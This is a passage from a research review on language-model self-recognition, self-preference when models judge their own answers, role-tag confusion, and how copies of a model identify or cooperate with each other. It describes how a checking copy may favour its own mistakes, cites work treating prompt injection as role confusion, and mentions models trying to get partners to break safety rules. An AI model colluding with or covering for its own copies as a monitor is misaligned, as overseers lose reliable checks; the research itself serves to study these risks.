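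Davidson and colleagues found that none of the ten models they tested consistently recognised its own writing. Some models picked out their own answers more than 90% of the time on particular questions, often because of stock openings, refusals or unusual formatting. But at most five models scored above 70% on any one question, and models did no better on their own questions than on other models'.

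When asked to identify its own answer from a pair, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently could tell the answers apart but usually mistook Opus's for its own. The results were much the same when the researchers asked which answer each model preferred, and they concluded that models were picking the answer they judged best.

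Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that Llama 3 8B's apparent ability to recognise its own writing depended partly on length. The model at first distinguished its texts from those of people and, in three of four collections, from those of other models, but its texts were often longer. After the researchers cut all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own from a person's, but hardly from another chat model's. When shown one text at a time, it distinguished its own writing from human writing better than chance in three collections, scoring between 57% and 66%, but not in the fourth.

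Length may still have been valid evidence of authorship. The base model, which had no chat training, also responded to the difference in length but labelled the longer texts as someone else's. The chat model correctly labelled longer texts as its own, perhaps because its training had exposed it to its own long answers.

Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the chat model's activations related to claiming authorship. They took texts that the model had judged correctly and subtracted its average activations for human texts from those for its own. Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. The direction also worked when the researchers applied it only to the text the model was reading, so it changes how the model represents the text's authorship, correctly or not, and doesn't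 just make the answer "yes" more likely.

### Why the results depend on the test

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in test design. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) ran several designs on up to 21 models, with texts ranging from summaries to code. Models usually did better when shown two texts than when shown one, as *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) also found. They also did better when the texts appeared inside a user message than as earlier assistant messages.

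The quality of the writing affected recognition scores in every design. Models were good at telling their own text from that of models with much lower ratings on a public leaderboard, but did worse than chance against models with much higher ratings. In the two-text tests, how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in its recognition scores, depending on the type of writing.

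Some recognition remained after allowing for quality. For authors with equal ratings, the researchers estimated that 21 of 23 model configurations would score above 50% with two texts in a user message. With a single text under the assistant tag, all the estimates were within five percentage points of chance. The single-text design most resembles an agent rereading its own history, so the higher scores from paired texts are a poor guide to what an agent would notice in a conversation.

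The ten models that Bai and colleagues tested did badly at both tasks. When asked whether they had written a text, they averaged 82% accuracy for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500 words, but always answering no would have scored 90%. When asked to pick the author from a list of ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about chance. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Their reasoning often linked good writing with these two families.

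Newer models are much better at naming the developer whose model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and gave the judges no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They did far worse on texts by the other eight developers' models, where the best result was Fable 5.2's 35%.

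Naming the exact model is still hard. Fable 5.2 did so correctly for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The three judges also attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, possibly because the developers trained these models on Claude's output. A Claude model may therefore recognise the Claude style without being able to tell its own text from that of another Claude model or a model that writes much like Claude.

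### Preference for one's own text

If models favour their own writing, a pair in which one copy writes and the other checks may let mistakes through. It is hard to show that this preference is a bias, because a strong model's text may be better. A model judging answers can also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and whatever led to the mistake can also make it look right.

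*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to separate these causes. The method measures how often a model, acting as the judge, votes for its own wrong answer to a question, then replaces that answer with a wrong one from a model of similar ability and measures again. Only the extra votes for its own answer count as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that uncertainty on hard questions accounts for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier studies measured. It also cites evidence that judges favour text they find easy to predict, so a model could favour its own writing without recognising it.

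Training experiments provide more direct evidence of a link between recognition and preference. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to pick out their own text, then had them rank several models' answers to 805 instructions. In the most effective version, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B usually ranked its own answers lower than before.

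The researchers also trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. This suggests that a model can come to prefer text it has learned to claim, even when another model wrote it. But the training rewarded GPT-OSS for selecting Qwen's text, so it may have learned to favour that style without forming any view about who wrote it.

### Recognising a character's style

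Large models can recognise very short texts as their own if they wrote them in their usual voice. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on one-sentence summaries of news articles. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero for human ones. The figure was 0.05 for summaries it had written while playing a pirate and 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian.

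The model could recognise the pirate's writing if it was playing the pirate while judging. Across 22 characters, when it judged text by the character it was playing, it gave an average probability of 0.78 that the text was its own. It confused some similar characters, however. As the pirate it gave 0.97 to text it had written as a dragon, but as the dragon it gave only 0.30 to the pirate's text. The same weights produced all of these summaries, so the model was recognising how a character writes, not which network wrote the words.

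Two copies of a model might therefore look like different authors to each other if their roles give them distinctive, contrasting styles, but probably not if they play a customer and a hotel clerk who both write like a polite assistant.

A model may also respond to its own writing without being able to report that it recognises it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they read different texts. The measure is entropy,

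H = −Σ p × log p,

where p is the probability of each possible token. H is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was least uncertain when reading its own.

An assistant tag lowered Llama's uncertainty further. Llama's base version and chat models with about 2 billion parameters showed almost no difference between their own and other models' answers. In saved versions of OLMo 3 32B, supervised fine-tuning produced the effect only under the assistant tag. Preference training then extended it to text in a user message or with no tag.

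In self-play, the partner's messages have the same style as the model's own. Each copy could therefore assign higher probability to its next words than with another partner, which might contribute to the narrow endings of conversations without a task. G. and Lindsey did not test conversations between copies, and note that their models were well behind the frontier.

### Words put in a model's mouth

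*Prefilling* means writing part of an assistant message on a model's behalf. Lindsey (2026) used it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to study how Claude models judge whether they meant to say something.

The model read a sentence and had to reply with the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but added activations representing "bread" while the model read the original sentence. The model then often accepted the word as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it.

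Adding the activations after the prefilled word did not have this effect. Activations for the matching word also worked better than those for an unrelated word. Both results suggest that the model compares its reply with what it had been preparing to say. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly among the Claude models Lindsey tested, all now old. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

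G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to choose a food and explain why the food was interesting, then asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Nobody had, and the model correctly said so. They then replaced its stored activations for the first request with those for a request to describe haggis. The model now said that someone else had written the start, although it had written the whole answer, because its chosen food no longer matched the apparent request. The same error occurred with all eight topics they tried.

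The same swap could also hide real prefilling. On five topics where the model normally detected the planted words, giving it activations from a matching request lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict to 0.16 or less. The activations that changed the verdict were separate from those that tracked how surprising the text was. A model can therefore respond to its own style and check its intentions through separate processes.

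This check could separate two copies when style cannot, because each copy's next message depends on its own history. If a program inserted the hotel agent's reply into the customer agent's history under the assistant tag, the customer might notice that it had been preparing to say something else. But that intention depends on the context rather than on a particular running instance, so a fresh copy with the customer's complete history would compute the same intention and could also disown the message.

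### Role tags and writing style

Many models do not use the assistant tag when asked who wrote a message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put identical short descriptions into assistant, user and system messages, then asked the model who had written them. The descriptions contained no "I" or "you" and could have been written by someone other than the model, so the role tag was the only useful clue.

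Only 7 of 25 openly available models claimed assistant messages as their own clearly more often than other messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. Thirteen models, including those seven, internally distinguished assistant messages from both user and system messages. The other six of these thirteen did not use that distinction in their answers.

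Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the models that could answer. When they gave an assistant message the mark of a user message, the model almost stopped claiming to have written it. The reverse edit made models claim to have written user messages, though the size of the effect varied widely. After either edit, the models could still read the text correctly and do arithmetic.

The mark also affected which role a model took. In a guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if that message carried the assistant tag, and make a guess if it carried the user tag. Nobody asked the model who had written the message. In every version of the game where the unedited model followed the tag, editing the mark moved its behaviour in the expected direction.

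The word "assistant" is not always enough to create the mark. Qwen3.8's chat format normally adds an empty reasoning section to assistant messages. When the model answered without reasoning, removing that section from such a message lowered the probability that the model claimed the message as its own from 0.79 to 0.10. An agent's ability to identify its own messages may therefore depend on small details of how the program formats its history.

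*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that when a message's tag and style suggest different speakers, a model's internal representation of the speaker tends to follow the style. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who used neutral descriptions that gave no hint of a speaker. A model may follow the tag when the text is neutral, but not when the style strongly suggests another speaker.

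### Detecting a model in the user's place

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported how well Claude models could spot user messages written by a model. It took real sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and summarised each user message and the user's general manner. A model expanded the summaries back into full messages, then had to tell the real conversations from the imitations.

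Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, according to *Section 7*, an unofficial summary of that part of the card. Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.13, while Haiku 4.5 was at chance. Each model judged its own imitations of human writing, so better imitation made the test harder, and the rising scores mean detection improved faster than imitation. Mythos Preview's imitations included typos, long file paths and short, unexplained commands. Haiku 4.5 took many of these human habits for signs of AI writing.

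To pass the test, a model only needs to notice that the text sounds like AI, not recognise its own style, because the only alternative to the imitation is a human. Current models do this very well. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. An agent may therefore notice that its "user" is a model without knowing which model, let alone that the user is a copy of itself.

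### What this implies for a live dialogue

In self-play, both copies of a model write in the same style, so getting better at recognising that style would not help a copy tell itself from its partner. A copy that relied on style alone would conclude that it had written both sides of the conversation. A model that does well on the usual recognition tests could therefore be more likely to confuse itself with its partner.

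The user tag on the partner's messages should prevent this, but those messages usually sound like an assistant's. If style can outweigh the tag, a copy may represent its partner's messages partly as its own, which could contribute to echoing. Researchers could test this with Li and colleagues' method by measuring the internal mark on both agents' messages in a hotel negotiation, then strengthening it on the customer's messages to see whether the customer echoes less often.

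In the guessing game, changing the apparent author of one message changed the role the model took. This may also explain why relabelling the history stopped the echoing in Luo and Laban's conversations. But the Salesforce negotiations suggest that correct labels are not enough, since an agent can identify which messages it wrote and still write the next one in the wrong role.

Tests on isolated texts are more relevant to agents that share notes or files, where role tags do not identify the author of each passage. An agent that finds an unsigned paragraph in a shared plan can judge who wrote it only from its style and content. If a copy of the agent wrote the paragraph, the style will probably match the agent's own, and the agent may treat the copy's decision as its own. Signing each entry with the author's name would give the agent information it cannot get from the style.

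## Whether a model knows who its partner is, and what changes when it is told

An agent that doesn't recognise its own sentences could still work out what sort of partner it is talking to, for example from how the partner solves a problem. This ability is called *interlocutor awareness*. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it in nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. A different team measured identity drift.

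### Guessing the partner's family

The models answered questions and then tried to name the model family that wrote each answer. They could also choose "Cannot Identify". Maths solutions and code showed how a model reasons, news summaries and chat replies showed its style, and answers about elections and moral situations showed its values.

Many models correctly attributed more than 90% of the answers from their own family. But a model that names its own family every time would get 100% on this measure. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the F1 score,

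F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

where R is the share of a family's answers that the model attributes to that family, and P is the share of those attributions that are right.

In one comparison, the two GPT models had F1 scores of 0.34 for recognising GPT and almost zero for every other family. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so if every model wrote the same number of answers, a guesser that always answered "GPT" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 2/9 and an F1 score of about 0.36. The GPT models' apparent skill at recognising their own family may therefore be little more than a tendency to answer "GPT".

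The two Claude models scored 0.42 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT. Picking one of these two names at random would give about 0.31 for each, so the Claude models had some ability. But they recognised GPT about as well as their own family.

Models were better at identifying another model's family when that model had come out before their own training data ended. They were right about 33.8% of answers from these older models and 14.9% of answers from newer ones, while random guessing would give 20%. Choi and colleagues think that a model learns to recognise others by reading their output in training. Some of the gap may also come from the models' habit of answering "GPT", since GPT-4o mini was one of the older models.

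Identifying the exact model was much harder. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet read code written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model in the same family, it named the right family 42% of the time but never the right model.

The researchers also let models chat for up to three turns before guessing, without asking directly who the partner was. Longer conversations helped most guessers, but didn't consistently help the GPT and Claude models. One measure was generous because it counted a success if at least one of up to ten conversations led the guesser to the right model family. With ten conversations, random guessing among the six families would succeed about 84% of the time.

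All these models are old, and newer ones name a text's developer far more accurately, as Desai and colleagues found.

### Claudes that dispute who is Claude

Several people have shared anecdotes, without systematic counts, about how Claude models react when another Claude's messages arrive in the user slot and nothing in the prompt explains this.

In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Henry Zhang describes a weekend of connecting pairs of Claudes. Both copies had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the conversation began with "Hello there". The first copy replied as an assistant would. The second received this reply as a user message and corrected its partner, claiming to be Claude itself. Soon each copy insisted that it was Claude and that its partner was the human user.

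The outcome depended on the model. In one run, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 gave in after two exchanges, apologised and agreed it was the human. It then asked for tips on working from home and complained that chores distracted it. Zhang took over the partner's turn and suggested the conversation was going in circles, but the copy rejected this and stayed in character. Copies of Sonnet 4.5 never conceded. Copies of Opus 4.6 accepted within a few turns that they were probably both AIs, and began addressing the person who had set up the conversation.

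Others who connect Claudes in this way report that Sonnet and Haiku models often struggle to accept that their partner is another Claude, and that even Opus 4.5 sometimes doesn't realise it.

The copies may have recognised Claude's style despite these disputes. A person could have pasted a chatbot's reply into the user slot, and the copies may have assumed that a conversation has only one Claude. Sonnet 4's concession resembles the role flips in CAMEL, except that the copy changed both its job and its account of what it was.

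Shared knowledge can also mislead a copy. In another run, the system prompt told each Opus 4.6 copy that it was the only real Claude and that an impostor would claim otherwise. Zhang, posing as one copy, quoted the exact wording of a tool description. The real copy concluded that its partner must be the human who had written the description. Its partner was human, but the quote didn't prove it, because another copy with the same instructions could have quoted the same words.

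### Asking a model whether its partner is a copy

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) tested a more controlled version of this situation in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. Each of nine models questioned a partner and then decided whether the partner was the same model as itself. The partner was either a real copy or a different model told to imitate the questioner. The table shows how often three leading models accepted the partner as a copy.

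| Questioner | Real copy | Opus 4.6 as impostor | Gemini 3.1 Pro as impostor | GPT-5.4 as impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | – | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 of 40 | 17 of 40 | – | 28 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 38 | – |

Opus accepted GPT-5.4 as a copy of itself every time, so its high acceptance rate for real copies is not evidence that it can recognise them. GPT-5.4 rejected most of its own copies under the original prompt and all 19 under a reworded one. Under the original prompt, though, it accepted real copies more often than impostors, so it may have had some ability to tell them apart that was masked by its tendency to say no.

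In one conversation, Opus asked its partner, Gemini, "Are you performing 'Claude-ness' more than you normally would?" Gemini said that it was. Opus wrote that such well-judged answers almost made it more suspicious, but it still concluded that it was talking to a copy of itself.

Opus relied heavily on style. In another version, the researchers told the questioners to ignore style, avoid asking about identity, and set their partner a substantive task, such as a maths or coding problem. Opus then caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 conversations, down from 22 of 40, but still accepted all 25 real copies of itself. Opus also found Gemini's imitation almost impossible to detect when Gemini had prepared by questioning a real Opus.

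These results make the Claude disputes easier to interpret. A model's answer about its partner's identity depends partly on what the partner writes and partly on the model's tendency to answer yes. Two copies could therefore correctly agree that they are the same model without either having good evidence for it.

### Adapting to a named partner

A prompt can also name the partner. Choi and colleagues had one model, acting as a tutor, explain a maths problem to another without giving the answer. The pupil had to solve the problem from the explanation alone. The tutor's prompt referred to the pupil either as "another agent" or by its model name.

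Pupils usually did better when the tutor knew which model they were. Weaker pupils, such as Mistral 7B, improved by up to 10%, but strong ones barely changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a noticeably better tutor when it knew that its pupil was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the improvement may have come from tutors doing more of the pupils' work. When o4-mini knew it was helping Mistral, it wrote a more detailed explanation that nearly gave away the answer.

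Models also adapted to a named judge. Each model answered 100 questions twice, once knowing which model would judge the answer and once with an "Anonymous" judge. Most judges preferred the answers written with the judge named. The clearest exception was DeepSeek judging its own answers, which picked those only 0.63 times as often as the ones written for an anonymous judge. In a similar test, models tried to get a partner to break its safety rules, and knowing the partner's name gave no clear benefit.

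The prompts never gave a false name. The tutoring gains for weak pupils suggest that models used what they knew about the partner, but naming any well-known judge might have led a model to write a better answer.

### Playing for points against oneself

A tutor can use a pupil's name to judge how much help the pupil needs, but a player in a sharing game can use a partner's name only to predict what the partner will do. Olivia Long and Carter Teplica used such a game in *The AI in the Mirror*.

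The game had 20 rounds. In each round, both models received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. A model that contributed C points, when the two contributed T in total, gained

(10 − C) + 1.6 × T ÷ 2.

Suppose one model contributes 8 points and the other contributes 2. The pot of 10 grows to 16, and each model gets 8 back. The first model had kept 2 points, so it finishes the round with 10, while the second had kept 8 and finishes with 16.

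Every point in the pot returns 0.8 to the model that contributed it and 0.8 to its partner. In a single round, each model therefore earns more by contributing nothing, whatever its partner does. But each gets 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if both contribute nothing.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt described the partner either as another AI agent or by the model's own name, so GPT-4o's prompt could say that it was playing with GPT-4o when the partner was Sonnet. The prompt also instructed the model to be "collective" (put the common good first) or "selfish" (maximise its own points), or gave it only the rules ("neutral"). The models played 100 games with each combination of instructions and partner description.

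In the first study, the program repeated the rules and the partner's name before every round, and the models explained each choice. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the prompts, and the researchers dropped the reminders and the explanations. The table shows how the average contribution changed when the prompt used the model's own name.

| Instructions to both models | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
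|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective, with reminders | −2.25 | −0.44 | −1.10 | −2.83 |
| Neutral, with reminders | +0.51 | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| Selfish, with reminders | +2.98 | +3.25 | +1.96 | +2.64 |
| Collective, reworded | −0.47 | −0.26 | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| Neutral, reworded | +0.30 | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.40 |
| Selfish, reworded | +0.15 | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.63 |

With reminders, collective pairs gave less when told they faced themselves, and selfish pairs gave more. With the reworded prompts, most of these effects shrank and some reversed. No average change was larger than 1.3 points across the nine combinations of instructions.

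A difference in the prompts may explain the large increase among selfish pairs. In the paper's appendix, the selfish prompt with an unnamed partner begins "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff", but the version with the model's name lacks this line. The main text's copy of that version includes it. If the models received the appendix version, naming the partner also removed the instruction to be selfish, which could raise contributions by itself. The increase mostly disappeared with the reworded prompt, which contained a selfish instruction in both versions.

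The neutral prompts with reminders give the cleanest comparison because they differed only in how they described the partner. Their effects were at most about half a point out of 10.

The drop among collective pairs is harder to dismiss. Long and Teplica suspect that the models treated their partner as an equally capable player that might keep its points. The models rarely wrote about playing against themselves, though they occasionally mentioned that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities.

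The reminders may also have made the models wary. Sonnet 4 sometimes treated them as messages from a person, and in one game it wrote, "This is the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". Because the wording, reminders and explanations changed together, the second study cannot show which of them had strengthened the effects.

### Four real copies

Only the third study used real copies. Four copies of the same model, given the same instructions, played 50 games together in each setting. The program still multiplied the pot by 1.6 but divided it by four, so a contributed point returned only 0.4 points to the copy that gave it. The copies never exchanged messages and saw only totals, so they could not recognise each other by style.

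With the collective prompt, copies of Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more per round when the prompt said their partners were Sonnet 4. Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more, and Qwen3 contributed more during the first five rounds. The first study found a drop instead.

With neutral instructions, Sonnet 4 gave more during the first half of the game, and the other models did not change significantly. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 gave less after the first few rounds, and Sonnet 4 did not change significantly. GPT-4o's behaviour did not change significantly with any of the instructions.

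The partners were real copies whichever description the models received, so the changes came from the wording of the prompt. But the wording differed in more than the name. The prompt without the name described the model as playing "against three other AIs" and referred to them as opponents, while the prompt with the name used "with" instead of "against" and didn't mention opponents. This friendlier wording could have increased contributions even if the name had no effect.

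### A sense of self or a reaction to a name

These games show that a few words about the partner can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model understood the name as its own. No prompt told GPT-4o that it was GPT-4o, so it could realise it was facing itself only if it already knew its own name. Models do not always know their names, as GPT-5 showed in Bai and colleagues' authorship test.

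A better experiment would change only the description of the partner in the prompt. The prompt could describe Sonnet 4's partner as "Claude Sonnet 4", "GPT-4o", a model with an invented name, or "a copy of you". If Sonnet 4 changed its contributions by the same amount for every name, it would be reacting to the presence of a name. If only "Claude Sonnet 4" and "a copy of you" had an effect, it would be using knowledge about itself.

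Even this would not show a sense of self. A model might cooperate with a copy only because it expects the copy to make the same choice, and the same reasoning would apply to any partner that makes decisions the same way. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by telling models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%.

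The models played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b points on average. Defecting earns 1, because the partner defects either way. So the model does better by cooperating if b is more than one half.

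People disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the model's choice does not cause its partner's. But several models seemed to use it. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o almost always defected. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

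In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to earn points for themselves and rarely mentioned the common good. They seem to have cooperated because of what they predicted their partner would do, rather than out of loyalty to a copy. Cooperation was much harder with more than two players, so four copies in a public goods game might not respond to similarity the same way.

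Similarity scores could also change behaviour even when they meant nothing. Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when the score was higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored these scores, though they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

The researchers then calculated scores from the models' real answers and had the models play each other. When the scores measured how often two models gave the same answers on a very hard exam, the models almost always defected. When the scores came from moral dilemmas or personality questions, the same models mostly cooperated.

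Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln that comes closer to separating similarity from identity. The researchers told agents whether their partner would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on this expectation of shared reasoning, not on whether the partner was the same model.

Shared reasoning predicts what a copy will do better than a shared name or shared weights. Two copies of Sonnet 4 may choose very differently if one is instructed to act selfishly and the other to act for the collective.

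## A guessing game in which agents must behave differently

Two copies could do well in the sharing games by making the same choice, but in other tasks this leads to failure. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of agents on one such task, a guessing game that psychologists developed for people. A program picks a hidden target. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to the target. The agents cannot talk or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many of them are playing. After each round, they all receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

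Suppose two copies have a target of 7 and always guess the same number, so their sum is always even. If both guess 3, the sum is 6, which is too low. Both move up to 4, and the sum is 8, which is too high. They go back to 3, and the sum alternates between 6 and 8 forever. They would win if one copy stayed at 3 while the other moved to 4, but nothing in the game determines which one should stay.

The game is harder for ten identical agents, because they can only reach multiples of ten. When Riedl simulated groups of simple programs that all followed the same search rule, a group won only if the target was divisible by the group's size.

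Randomness can help the agents behave differently. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of winning by about 50%. Each extra group member lowered the odds by about 8%.

### Three sets of instructions

The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt explained the game and listed the agent's own past guesses with the feedback. It also told every agent to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. This is good advice for one player, but it pushes ten players towards the same guess.

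The *persona* prompt added a description of a character, such as Andrej, a quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. Each group drew ten characters from a set of 20.

The third prompt kept the personas and added an instruction that Riedl summarises as "think about what other agents might do". The full wording also included the suggestion that others might be guessing higher or lower, and an instruction to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Because the agents were directly instructed to complement each other, they did not have to discover the value of doing so by thinking about each other.

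Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 235B, using 100 groups per prompt. These four models and the one in the original experiment are now old.

### Separating redundancy from synergy

Two agents' guesses can carry the same information about what happens next, or they can be informative only in combination. Riedl distinguished these cases using *partial information decomposition*. This method builds on mutual information, I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

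If X₁ and X₂ are two agents' current guesses and Y is something about the next round, the information that the guesses give about Y has four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

*Redundancy*, R, is information that either guess provides on its own. U₁ is information that only the first guess provides, and U₂ is information that only the second provides. *Synergy*, S, is information that only the two guesses together provide. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and Y is whether they match, one coin alone gives no information about Y, but both together determine it, so the whole bit is synergy.

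Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that identical agents can supply only redundancy. The first agent's guess alone provides R + U₁. If the second agent always makes the same guess, seeing it adds nothing, so U₂ + S = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero. Swapping the agents shows that U₁ is also zero, which leaves only R.

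The mutual information for each guess alone and for both together gives three equations, but there are four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one part separately. A common choice is

R = the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

Riedl used an older definition for the main results and this one as a check.

Before the calculation, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and then sorted the results into high and low. With ten agents and a target of 73, for example, a guess of 8 becomes 8 − 7.3 = 0.7. For each pair of agents, Y was the combination of the two agents' next guesses. A group's synergy score was the median over all its pairs.

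Another test looked at the group's error, V, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target. It compared how well the error predicts its own next value with what the agents' separate guesses predict:

I(V; next V) − Σ I(Xₖ; next V).

A positive result means the group as a whole contains information that the agents taken separately do not. Redundancy lowers the score, because the formula subtracts the same information once for each agent that provides it.

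A third measure, I₃, is the information that three agents' guesses jointly give about the group's next error. G₃ is I₃ minus the information given by the best pair among the three. If G₃ is positive, the three guesses together give more information about the error than any two of them do.

### Testing whether a difference belongs to an agent

These measures could be high even if no agent behaved consistently, so Riedl compared them with shuffled versions of the same games. Suppose one agent guesses 3, 3, 3 and its partner guesses 2, 5, 4. The sums are 5, 8 and 7. Swapping their guesses in the first and third rounds gives 2, 3, 4 and 3, 5, 3. The sums stay the same, but neither agent repeats one number throughout. If a measure drops after many such swaps, it depended on which agent made which guess. Another shuffle shifts the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, which preserves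 each agent's own pattern but breaks the coordination between agents.

Riedl also fitted three statistical models to the guesses in each group, after subtracting the equal share:

- m₀: guess = average + effect of the round + noise
- m₁: m₀ + a constant difference for each agent
- m₂: m₁ + a separate trend over time for each agent

If m₁ fits clearly better than m₀, some agents consistently guess higher than others. If m₂ fits clearly better than m₁, the agents also change at different rates. A group counted as differentiated if either comparison was statistically significant.

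A difference that began by chance could also pass this test. Because each prompt lists the agent's own past guesses, an agent that happens to guess 13 while the others guess 12 may keep guessing slightly higher in later rounds. This may be one reason so many groups with the plain prompt counted as differentiated.

### What the prompts changed

With GPT-4.1, personas increased the share of differentiated groups, and the added instruction increased it further. Riedl attributes the differences in the plain groups to random variation and temporary drift. Riedl found that personas gave agents stable differences, but only the added instruction made those differences complementary, so that the agents also adjusted towards their shared target.

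I₃ is the strongest evidence for the second part. Corrected for bias, it was close to zero with the plain and persona prompts but clearly positive with the added instruction (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴). The agents' guesses reliably predicted how the group's error would develop only with that instruction.

However, I₃ can also be high when agents provide the same information. G₃ was about zero with the added instruction, so the best pair predicted the error as well as all three agents did. Riedl describes the stable state as "informationally redundant". Pairwise synergy was also less common in this condition. It was significant in 18% of groups, compared with 37% with the plain prompt and 44% with personas.

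In a stricter version of the synergy test, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels and removed the pattern that simple search programs would produce. Only the groups with the added instruction passed (p = 0.025). But with a linear time trend removed instead, those groups failed and the groups in the other two conditions passed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the instruction coordinated the agents than that it gave them complementary roles.

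The effects were also small. In the test on the group's error, the median effect across all groups was 0.07 bits after removing time trends, compared with about 1 bit of uncertainty about the next error. About 3.5% of groups passed this test individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the combined evidence from all 600 games was significant.

GPT-4.1 did not win significantly more often with any of the prompts. The other models' results were more varied:

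| Model | Won, plain | Won, personas | Won, personas and instruction | Differentiated, plain | Differentiated, personas | Differentiated, personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

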